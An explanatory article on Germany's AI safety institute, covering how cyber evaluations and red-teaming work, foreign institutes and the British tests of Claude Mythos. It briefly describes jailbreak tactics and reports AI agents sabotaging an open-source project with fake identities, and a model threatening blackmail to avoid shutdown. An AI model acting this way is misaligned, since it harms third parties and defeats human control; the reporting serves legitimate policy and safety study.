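# Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute (AISI Deutschland)

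## What an AI safety institute does, and the German authorities involved

AISI Deutschland, Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute, is a federal body set up to test advanced AI models and advise the German government on their capabilities and risks. The Federal Ministry of the Interior (BMI) and the Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation (BMDS) jointly established it, following a decision by the National Security Council, a committee of the federal government, on 8 June 2026. They formally launched it in Berlin on 31 August 2026. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), a notice based on government information, describes it as a "think and do tank" and not a regulator. In its first phase, the institute consists of existing capacity at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), and is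 not a separate legal entity.

The institute was founded over the course of the summer, so press reports seem to disagree about the date. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* (2026), published on the evening of 8 June, already described the government as founding the institute in its headline. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), a BMDS spokesperson confirmed in early August that the core at the two agencies was at work. The formal announcement followed on 31 August, and news reports that evening, such as Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), treated it as the start. Before the launch, much of the debate referred to the institute as DE-AISI.

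### How an evaluation works

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate. Governments want one because the companies that build the models know the most about them but also have a commercial interest in them. Without an institute, a ministry concerned about hospitals, banks and power grids would learn about a new model from the developer's announcement. When Germany's National Security Council approved the German institute in June, it tasked it with analysing the capabilities and risks of modern models, working with similar bodies abroad and developing common standards with them, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

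Most of this work relies on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. A typical evaluation might test whether a new model could break into a company's computer network without human help.

That question is too loose to test, so the evaluators narrow it. They pick one dangerous capability and define success so that nobody can argue about it afterwards: starting from an ordinary employee's computer, the model must copy a particular file from a protected server. Then they build the task. They set up a small imitation company network, with no connection to the internet, and plant weaknesses of the kind that real networks have. They also divide the attack into steps:

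1. map the network;
2. find a machine with outdated software;
3. take over that machine;
4. find a password on it;
5. use the password to enter the server;
6. copy the file.

The task is divided into steps because many models will fail before the last one, and "four steps out of six" is a much more useful result than "failed".

The evaluators then run the test. A language model on its own only produces text, so they connect it to a small program that takes each command the model writes, executes it in the imitation network and returns the output. The model then writes the next command, and the loop continues until it has copied the file out of the network or reached the limit on time and computing power. The evaluators repeat the run many times, since the same model may get stuck at the second step on one attempt and finish on the next. They also record the limit, because a model that is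 stuck after one hour might finish within ten, so a score means very little without it.

A minister also can't judge the threat from "five steps out of six" alone, so the evaluators compare the model with people. They give the same network to experienced security professionals and measure how far they get and how long they take. If a professional needs two working days and the model needs an hour, people who could already carry out attacks can now do so faster. The evaluators can also give the network to beginners, half of them with the model's help and half without. If only the beginners with the model succeed, the number of possible attackers has grown, which is arguably worse for a government.

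Finally, the institute reports which model it tested, with which tools and budget, and how far the model got. It then has to explain which systems in the country are exposed, how soon other models might reach the same level, and what defenders could do first. Under the proposals surveyed by Pralle and colleagues, the German institute would also write regular situation assessments for the whole federal government, alongside the technical evaluations. An institute without regulatory power can do no more than report, and others decide whether to patch a server, warn the banks or ask the developer to delay a release.

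The think tank cep cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute that used such tests. At first, models could complete fewer than two steps of an attack on their own, and less than two years later they could complete more than 20. Cep also puts the cost of an attack at about €75, converted from an estimate of £65 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

Such figures can overstate the danger, because an imitation network that nobody monitors for intruders is easier to break into than a well-defended real one. They can also understate it, because a model that failed might have got further with better tools or a larger budget. It is therefore much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than to show that it has one.

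### Red-teaming, frontier models and access

Red-teaming is a looser kind of testing, with no fixed task or score, in which testers play the adversary and look for any way to make a model or its safeguards fail. They might disguise a request for attack code as a homework exercise, or split it into pieces that each look harmless. Institutes need both red-teaming and fixed tests like the network test above. Evaluators can repeat a fixed test on the next model and compare the scores, while red-teaming finds weaknesses that nobody thought to write a test for.

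The models in question are mostly frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Last year's frontier model may be ordinary today, and the category has no sharp boundary. Pralle and colleagues would like the institute to cover specialised models too where the risk is comparable. Their example is genome language models, which work on genetic sequences and could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. But they warn that defining "frontier" too broadly could overstretch the institute.

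When an institute tests a model matters as much as which model it tests. Pre-deployment access is a developer's permission for an outside body to test a model before its release. Testing at this stage gives the developer time to strengthen the safeguards and the government time to warn those at risk. After release, an institute can only describe a risk that already exists, and the model cannot be recalled if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone can copy and run them. The UK institute, on which Germany modelled its own, owes much of its international reputation to testing before release. AISI Deutschland has no regulatory powers to compel developers to give it access, so it depends on their trust.

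### Safety and security

The institute's full name contains both "safety" and "security", which ordinary German covers with one word, *Sicherheit*. In *The Institute for AI Safety and Security*, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) describes a safe system as one that operates reliably and without faults, and a secure system as one that withstands attack from outside.

In Germany, the BSI is responsible for security, meaning protection against attacks and misuse, and the BNetzA is responsible for safety, meaning whether models behave reliably and stay under human control. The break-in test is a security evaluation because it measures what an attacker could do with the model. In a safety evaluation, testers might give a model an ordinary office task with a restriction, such as not touching a certain folder, and watch whether it works around the restriction when the task gets difficult. Tests like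 this are motivated by the worry about loss of control, which is that a capable system might act against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct.

The distinction between the two helps divide up work, but some cases fall under both. A model that breaks out of its test environment to finish a task has a safety problem because it ignored its limits, and it also used hacking skills, which are the BSI's subject.

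### The German bodies

The **National Security Council** is a cabinet committee set up in summer 2025 and chaired by the Chancellor. *Der „Faktor Mensch“ im Nationalen Sicherheitsrat* (Meyer and Neumann, 2026) lists its tasks, which include coordinating security policy across the ministries and combining the government's scattered findings into one assessment. The interior and digital ministers are permanent members. Its staff unit in the Chancellery has thirteen posts, which Meyer and Neumann consider far too few even for its ordinary work, so detailed knowledge of AI models has to come from elsewhere.

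The **BMDS** is the digital ministry, under Karsten Wildberger. It is responsible for promoting AI in Germany and for much of the law that governs it, and it leans towards promotion. In a March 2026 speech on the German law that implements the EU's AI rules, the ministry argued that a country which regulates away every risk in advance leaves others to set the standards (Bundesregierung, 2026). Wildberger wanted the new institute to bring in world-class experts, test new models quickly and advise the government, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

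The **BMI**, under Alexander Dobrindt, is responsible for internal security, including defence against cyberattacks, and oversees the BSI. At the institute's launch, Dobrindt stressed that AI has to stay controllable. The digital industry association Bitkom had recommended in *AI Security Institute* (2026) that the institute answer to the BMDS, and that the BMI, the Chancellery and the defence ministry take part without making it unclear who was in charge. The government instead had the BMDS and the BMI set up the institute jointly.

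The **BSI**, Germany's cybersecurity authority, issues warnings, minimum standards and recommendations (Zinn 2026, *Germany is reinforcing its digital defences*). Its work on AI predates the new institute. Several of its teams work on topics ranging from traffic-sign recognition to neural networks in general, and it holds a yearly workshop with the TÜV association and a Fraunhofer institute on how to audit AI systems. This experience is useful, but auditing a traffic-sign reader, which has one narrow task, is much simpler than testing a frontier model that can attempt almost anything.

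The **BNetzA** began as a regulator of networks such as electricity, gas, telecommunications and railways. It now has a role in AI safety because Germany has made it the central authority for enforcing the EU's AI rules. It announced that role at the end of July, a month before the institute's launch (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). It also runs an advice desk for companies and is setting up a "regulatory sandbox", a controlled environment in which firms, especially smaller ones, can develop and test AI systems with the regulator's guidance.

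### Who supervises models and who supervises products

Those European rules are the EU AI Act, a regulation that applies in all member states. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, the kind that can write a letter, a program or a legal summary. National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for AI products and services that companies build for a particular use. If a firm sells software that ranks job applicants and runs on an American company's language model, the AI Office supervises the model and the national authorities supervise the software.

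The BNetzA is the central one of those authorities in Germany. In a statement to the Bundestag in March, the BSI (2026) welcomed the plan to link the BNetzA's market surveillance closely with the BSI's technical expertise.

AISI Deutschland is not part of this system. It does not supervise models or products, and the BSI has said that the institute is not meant to do regulatory work or market surveillance. It provides knowledge that Germany can use for its own purposes. Pralle and colleagues note that the AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's impact on the Union's market as a whole, while national security remains the responsibility of each member state. A finding that matters greatly to German waterworks may therefore not be a priority at EU level.

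The BNetzA enforces the AI Act and also supplies half of the institute, which is not supposed to enforce anything. Pralle and colleagues fear that this dual role could make developers reluctant to share confidential material.

### The Aerospace Center's institute

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has for years run a research institute called the "Institute for AI Safety and Security", which is separate from AISI Deutschland but likely to come up first in a search for that name. The DLR institute held its opening event in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn, in April 2022 (DLR, 2022) and has a second site in Ulm.

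Researchers at the DLR institute work on AI in machines and infrastructure, above all in transport, energy and aerospace. They study questions such as how an automated vehicle can perceive its surroundings reliably, how companies can share sensitive data without exposing it, and under what conditions an authority could approve an AI system that is still being updated while in use. The institute develops methods and technology for the people who build such systems, whereas AISI Deutschland examines models built by companies, most of them abroad, and reports to the federal government. The DLR institute is not part of AISI Deutschland's core, which draws only on the BSI and the BNetzA.

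## The first institutes abroad and Germany's delay, 2023 to early 2026

Britain opened the first AI safety institute on 2 November 2023, the last day of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institute was a permanent version of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team the government had spent four months building to evaluate frontier models, and it kept the same chair, Ian Hogarth. The UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, included messages from other governments. Canada and Japan welcomed the institute, Singapore agreed to develop tests with it, and the American commerce secretary promised to work with it "in lockstep". The German government wrote that it was "interestedly taking notice of the foundation of the AI Safety Institute" and looked forward to exploring cooperation. The wording is probably a stiff translation of a stock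 German official phrase, but the message was still the least enthusiastic in the release. Germany decided on an institute of its own two years and seven months later.

### The British institute

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper to Parliament, British ministers gave the institute three tasks: to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between companies, governments, researchers and the public. Testers would examine how a model could help criminals and weapon-makers, its effects on society (bias, manipulation, psychological harm), how well its safeguards held, and any ability to escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself to other machines.

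The paper also gives two reasons for the state to do this work. First, developers test their own models without a common standard, and outsiders cannot verify the results. Second, some tests require secret knowledge that governments do not share with companies. To judge whether a model gives useful help with a chemical weapon, for example, an evaluator has to know what useful help would look like. The second reason applies to any state with secrets of its own, including Germany.

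Ministers also made clear that the institute would not be a regulator, would not be responsible for decisions to release a model, and would not certify any system as "safe". Companies share information with it voluntarily. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, notes that it cannot force a developer to act on a finding, and that it has a reason to avoid harsh criticism, because the developer may not cooperate next time. The developer can mention the government's testing in its own model report without disclosing what the testers found.

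Wählisch also warns that the testing itself carries risks. In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One of them tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. To their credit, the institute's own staff noticed the behaviour and made it public, but a country that copies the British model also takes on this risk.

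The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse run jointly with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with the government's 2023 paper, which made bias and other social harms one of four priorities for testing. The 2025 announcement does not include loss of control among its examples of risks, but does not rule it out either.

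At first the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up that department, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, which works for the Prime Minister and the cabinet. The Cabinet Office is now also responsible for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the civil service.

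### The American institute and its new mission

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce at about the same time, and Britain named it as a partner on the day Britain launched its own institute. Under President Biden, the US institute worked to define the risks of AI systems and gave guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it, again voluntarily.

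On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration gave the American institute a new mission and a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept much of the testing work and was to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards agency. Like the British institute, it works through voluntary agreements with developers and cannot order a company to hand over a model.

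The new part was competition with other countries. Lutnick told CAISI to compare American systems with those of adversaries, to look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. He did not name the EU AI Act, but it is an obvious candidate. A German ministry that used CAISI's findings would therefore be relying on an agency ordered to resist the kind of rules Germany has to enforce. The findings might still be good, but the ministry would have little say in which questions the agency studied or which results it shared.

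By November 2026 the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, says that the centre had stopped publishing its research. One director had lost the post within days of being hired in April, the next had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings, while others think that proximity to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

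### France's institute without a legal form

France showed that a country could have an institute without founding an organisation. Its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, started on 31 January 2025 as a common roof for four existing bodies, as LNE (2025) describes. They are:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science;
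- LNE, the national testing laboratory, which had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems;
- PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation.

Two government offices jointly lead INESIA: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, and the Directorate General for Enterprise. It has no legal personality separate from its members.

INESIA's remit is wider than that of the British institute. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, called the link to the AI Act the major difference from the other institutes. INESIA covers all the systems that the Act regulates, including many that are neither generative nor especially advanced. It develops measurements and test procedures for the Act's requirements, such as those on robustness, cybersecurity and transparency, and helps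 the regulator apply them without taking over its powers. It also builds tests in French, including one with questions from the baccalaureate, the French school-leaving exam.

The German institute of 2026 resembles France's INESIA much more than it does the British institute that Germany named as its model. Both INESIA and the German institute began as joint efforts of existing bodies under two authorities, one responsible for security and the other for the economy or technology. But France made cooperation with the regulator part of INESIA's purpose, whereas the German advocates of an institute wanted to keep it separate from the regulator.

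### What Germany endorsed in Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit took place in May 2024, between the launches of the British and French institutes. It later became the main evidence in the argument that Germany was falling behind on its own promises. Ten countries and the European Union endorsed a short text there, which the British government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

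The wording is noncommittal. The leaders "commend" the work already under way to "create or expand public and/or government-backed institutions, including AI Safety Institutes". They express a "shared intent" to take steps towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety, which "may include" strengthening each other's capacity for research and testing, sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring incidents, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations. They also state a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. They do not commit to founding an institute, and they set no deadlines.

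The Statement was an annex to the Seoul Declaration, a broader political text with even looser wording. In the version on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, the participants support one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, "research programmes and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". A country with a research programme and a market regulator could consider this commitment met without founding an institute.

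German advocates later gave Seoul more weight than this. Fox and Leicht (2025) wrote in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* ("Why Germany needs an AI Security Institute") that Germany had joined in recommending that states found their own institutes. Pralle and colleagues treat the June 2026 decision as implementing a commitment Germany made in Seoul. Germany praised a model, promised to cooperate on it and then did not adopt it for two years, but the Seoul text does not support calling this a broken commitment.

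### The international network

The network that the leaders had hoped for in Seoul began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding statement, which Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy were the only endorsers of the Seoul Statement missing from the network, while Kenya had joined without endorsing it.

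Germany took part in the network only through the EU. Fox and Leicht called this indirect participation at best, and thought the European AI Office's position was awkward because it is a regulator among scientific institutes. They also wrote that Germany's absence went against the original plans.

They attribute that absence to the lack of a German institute, which is only partly convincing. A lack of political interest explains it at least as well. France became a founding member ten weeks before it launched INESIA. The founding statement refers to institutes "and government mandated offices", so a state could apparently send an existing body. If Germany had wanted to join in 2024, it could perhaps have nominated the BSI. Conversely, Wählisch's list of countries with institutes includes India, as does Fox and Leicht's, but India is not a member.

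Germany missed mostly technical work. Le Voyer describes joint experiments in which institutes in several countries run the same tests on a set of models and interpret the results together, including differences between languages and cultures. In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done with their own names earlier that year.

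Under the new name, the members completed their first joint guidance on evaluating models, presented in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers choosing a test that fits the question, keeping the settings and scoring constant so that results are comparable, finding ways to get the best performance out of a model, and keeping usable logs. Individual members also wrote on open problems. The French contribution advises institutes with little time, computing power or staff to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. This advice is useful for a newcomer and available to non-members.

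Membership in the network does not appear to bring access to unreleased models; developers grant that access to each institute separately. The member lists from December 2025 and from the network's 2026 meeting in Seoul still included the EU but not Germany. According to Pralle and colleagues, Germany's joint statements with Britain and France indicate that the new institute is to join the network.

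### The campaign from spring 2025

In Germany the case for an institute came from outside the government. Philip Fox and Anton Leicht of the German think tank KIRA, the Centre for AI Risks and Impacts, argued for one in the newsletter *Tagesspiegel Background* on 17 March 2025, a few weeks after a federal election and before the new government took office. KIRA sent the article to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries then responsible for digital affairs and the economy on the same day, according to its entry in the parliamentary lobby register.

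Fox and Leicht wanted a small body with a narrow job. It would spot new developments in AI early and explain their political meaning, advise the government on AI and national security, and do technical research on AI-related threats to national security. They ruled out new regulation and general study of how AI affects society. KIRA recommended a federally owned company (GmbH), which could hire quickly and pay more than an ordinary authority, and recommended that it eventually get access to classified information.

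Much of their argument is geopolitical. They wrote that Washington and Beijing treat AI as a technology with military uses and plan accordingly, and that Germany matters little in either country's plans. They pointed to a report from the Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, which proposed a coalition of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, who already share intelligence. Germany was not included, so they argued that it could not count on being part of joint defences against AI-enabled attacks or on benefiting from the best models.

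The paper's best argument is probably about information. Without its own experts, Germany depends on the Americans or the British to pass on a dangerous finding in time, and they may not do so if it affects their own interests first. Even when they do share a finding, someone in Berlin has to be able to judge it and act on it. A warning that a new model can attack control systems is of little use to a ministry where nobody can tell whether the test was realistic. The American centre's later decision to stop publishing strengthens this argument.

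Like KIRA, AI researchers in Germany called for an institute, in an open letter cited by Fox and Leicht. They complained that the country lacked a "joint and coordinated" approach while a second wave of institutes was forming abroad. Then, in October 2025, a group of researchers outlined an institute with a broader remit than the one KIRA had proposed.

### What the government relied on instead

The government was already active on AI in these years, particularly through the BSI's international work. In February 2025, for the AI summit in Paris, the BSI and agencies such as the Canadian cybersecurity centre co-signed the English version of ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), a French-led analysis of AI's cyber risks. Germany therefore had a competent authority working with foreign partners on cyber attack and defence, and did not need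 a new institute to take part in that work.

The fullest account of the official position in 2025 is Bundesregierung (2025), the government's written answer to thirty questions from the AfD, a right-wing opposition party. It was published on 22 July 2025 as Bundestag paper (Drucksache) 21/968. The AfD did not ask about an AI safety institute, but it did ask whether the government would set up a central testing body to monitor AI systems that can modify themselves. The government replied that a coming law would settle which authorities were responsible for market surveillance under the AI Act, and that ministries were still discussing the draft. It did not mention a plan for an institute anywhere in the answer.

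The German government's reasoning rested mainly on EU regulation. It left AI models to the AI Act and the AI Office, and planned no national rules. It also pointed out that the AI Office is responsible for monitoring unforeseen risks and reporting on them to the member states. Developers do not need permission to release a model, but they must notify the Commission if it carries systemic risk, and the EU's code of practice for developers provides for outside evaluations of such models.

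The government's account of Seoul fits this view. It wrote that the participating states had declared that they intended to promote cooperation on safety research in a network that included research programmes and supervisory authorities as well as safety institutes. This paraphrase of the Declaration is accurate, but also convenient for Germany, which had research programmes and was preparing a supervisory authority but had no safety institute. The government reported funding of about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 for research on safe and ethically responsible AI, plus €50 million a year for five university AI centres where some of this research takes place.

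The government wanted to strengthen the BSI where it did see a gap. The threat to cybersecurity was growing, and the BSI needed new powers to monitor the security of AI systems effectively. The government was considering whether to add these powers to the law that would implement the AI Act.

The government thought of AI risk as a matter of regulation, which the EU had taken charge of, and cybersecurity, which the BSI had taken charge of. Ministries were also busy deciding who would enforce the AI Act. These circumstances make the delay understandable, though none of them is a stated reason for having no institute.

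The government's answer to a question from the AfD shows the weakness of this arrangement. The party had asked what the government knew about tests in which Claude Opus 4, a model from the American developer Anthropic, threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to avoid being shut down. The model did so in 84 per cent of the scenarios, according to a press report the AfD cited. Two months after that report, the government replied that it had no further information and that it drew on various sources for its knowledge of such models, including the *International AI Safety Report*, an overview of published research. An institute could have asked Anthropic for details, or tried to reproduce the result and find out how far it depended on the artificial scenario.

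### Does Germany need its own institute?

The government's answer of July 2025 provides material for a decent case against a national institute. The AI Office has legal powers over developers that no national institute would have, and because it acts for a market of 27 countries, developers will find it harder to ignore than one ministry in Berlin. The BSI has expertise in cybersecurity. A third body would have to compete with both for a small number of experts. Wählisch, who does not oppose the institute, warns that without a clear division of labour Germany risks duplicate research, competing assessments and confusion about who must respond to a serious threat.

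The advocates also tend not to mention that a model's capabilities are largely the same everywhere. If the British institute finds that a model can take over a company network, the model can do so in Germany too, and repeating the test there adds confidence in the result but little new information.

Fox and Leicht replied to the first part of this case that the AI Office has no mandate for national security and, as a regulator, has a different job from an adviser. Because the AI Office can take action against developers, they will probably bring lawyers when they talk to it. They might tell an institute that only advises more. The AI Act also focuses on risk to the Union as a whole. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. This threshold doesn't take into account who is exposed to the model.

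Suppose a fairly small model were very good at finding flaws in one type of industrial control software, and most of the factories using that software were in Germany. The model's developer might never reach the threshold, and the AI Office could reasonably have larger worries, but for the German government the problem would be urgent. To notice it, someone would have to combine a test of the model with knowledge of which German plants run the software and how well they are protected, and some of that knowledge is confidential. This also answers the point about British tests, because the same capability can do more damage in one country than in another.

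The claim that the AI Office is enough is therefore weak. The advocates have a much harder time arguing that the BSI is not enough, because it is a national authority, answers to the Interior Ministry and already works on threats to German infrastructure. Member states are responsible for national security, which is, if anything, a reason to give the BSI the job. But the BSI's subject is cybersecurity, and a model that helps to design a pathogen or evades its operators' control raises questions for biologists and machine-learning researchers. Pralle and colleagues also point out that the BSI has enforcement powers in information security, so developers might be as guarded with it as with the AI Office.

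These are good reasons for new tasks, new staff and some distance from enforcement, but weaker reasons for a new organisation. France had already given four existing bodies a common programme without creating a legal entity, and a German government that did not want to wait for a law could do something similar with its existing authorities.

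## Claude Mythos and the decision of 8 June 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a frontier model called Claude Mythos Preview. The company had warned that the model could find security flaws in operating systems that attackers could exploit. Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) reported that Anthropic invited a selected group, mainly large technology companies and cybersecurity firms, to use Mythos under the name Project Glasswing, rather than making it generally available. Two months later Germany's National Security Council decided to create an AI safety institute.

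A restricted release gives defenders time to find and repair many of the flaws in their software before criminals have a comparable tool to find and exploit them. This head start only helps those with access to the model and people who use their software. Twelve technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, formed the inner circle, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. About 40 more organisations reportedly got access, but Anthropic did not name them. The company later extended the programme to around 150 further organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic öffnet Mythos für 150 weitere Organisationen* (2026).

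### The British evaluation

Britain's AI Security Institute was able to test the model, and within a month of the announcement it published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The main test, called "The Last Ones", was a much larger version of the break-in test described at the start. Its 32 steps run from first exploring a company network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

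They ran Mythos through it ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. Tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes, so the limit restricts how long the model can work. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of the ten runs, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic.

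The institute also gave Mythos shorter exercises called capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded at expert-level tasks 73 per cent of the time. No model could do any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025.

The three complete runs are probably more important than the 73 per cent, because errors add up over a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and a single failure ended the run, a model would need a success rate of about 96 per cent per step to finish three times in ten (0.963^32 ≈ 0.3). This is a rough illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and a model can try again, but it explains why a model can do well on separate tasks and still never finish an attack.

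Mythos completed the attack without human help in three of ten runs, which shows that it can do so but gives only a rough estimate of how often. The result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

The imitation network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that companies often have, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. They concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had such access. They could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems, which should include those of a large bank.

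However, the tests may understate what Mythos can do. It was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so it would probably have done better with a higher limit. It also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary office IT, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the controls themselves.

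By mid-May, the British institute had tested a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few runs, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, since no model had completed it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also fully took over the company network in its best attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic's decision to hold back one model could therefore give defenders a few months at most.

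### Banks, the BSI and access to the model

In Germany the debate was mostly about banks. American authorities had called in the heads of the most important US banks to warn them about Mythos, and by 16 April German banks were also discussing the risks with authorities, including the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the financial supervisor BaFin. Reuters reported that European Central Bank supervisors planned to question banks about the model.

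BaFin warned that financial firms had to be ready to deal quickly with vulnerabilities discovered in the near future. Unlike the danger in the British test, this one can affect a bank even if no criminal ever uses Mythos. If Glasswing members find hundreds of old flaws in common software and publish repairs, every bank that uses the software has to install them quickly, because attackers can use a published repair to locate the flaw. Banks with old systems that they can't easily take offline would struggle most.

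On 21 April the president of the Bundesbank, Joachim Nagel, asked for access to Mythos. Reuters' *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he called for all institutions to get the model, partly to prevent misuse. Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) quotes a narrower request, that "all relevant institutions should have access to such technology to avoid competitive distortions." Nagel was concerned at least partly that large American companies would have an advantage over everyone else. Wide access is in some tension with preventing misuse, since each additional user is another chance for the model to leak or be abused. Nagel was asking for the affected institutions to get access themselves, not for the state to test the model on their behalf.

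The state had no access either. Claudia Plattner, the president of the BSI, said in April that the agency expected Mythos to have significant consequences for the threat situation. The BSI had not been able to test the model, but had learned something about how it worked in personal conversations with the developers, according to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). Of the eight European cybersecurity authorities Politico asked, only the BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, heise online reported.

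After these conversations the BSI could pass on Anthropic's warning, but it couldn't check whether the warning was exaggerated.

It is unclear how far this changed later. On 9 June dpa wrote that the government "initially" had no access, which might suggest that it had some by then, but dpa mentioned only that the BSI was in contact with Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was to receive Mythos. The Decoder asked ENISA about this repeatedly over several days, but the agency could not comment. Access for ENISA would in any case have given Germany only an indirect view of the model.

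### The AI association's letter

On 7 May the KI Bundesverband, an association of more than 600 German AI companies, sent out a letter that used the British test as its main evidence. *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), signed by Rothe, Abbou and colleagues, cited the 32 steps and the three complete runs, and said that Europe had no access to such models, no reliable picture of what they could do, and no preparation for their use by states or criminals.

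The letter makes four demands:

- Germany and Europe should develop their own AI systems for detecting and stopping AI-supported attacks;
- the BSI's security standards and the national cybersecurity strategy should cover AI models, both as targets and as tools of attack;
- experts from business, research and the security authorities should form a national task force to analyse advanced models and plan defences;
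- the state should fund research on red-teaming.

The signatories reported the numbers correctly but left out the test conditions, most importantly the absence of defenders. They must mean the EU when they say "Europe", because Britain's institute had evidently had access to the model. That institute published its results, so Germany had a reasonable picture of the model's general abilities but no way to investigate its own questions about it.

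In May, the association asked for a project with a clear mandate and a tight schedule, run across several ministries, rather than an AI safety institute. It entered a demand for a national institute in the parliamentary lobby register only on 29 June, three weeks after the Council's decision, under the title *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026). In the entry, the association still gives AI-supported cyberattacks as the reason and again calls for Germany to have its own defensive AI systems.

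### What the Council decided

The National Security Council met on Monday, 8 June. It deliberates and decides in secret, as government spokesman Stefan Kornelius had announced the previous autumn, according to Table.Media's *National Security Council will meet in secret like its predecessor body* (2025). The public therefore knows about the decision mainly from the summary Kornelius gave that evening and from what ministers and officials added later.

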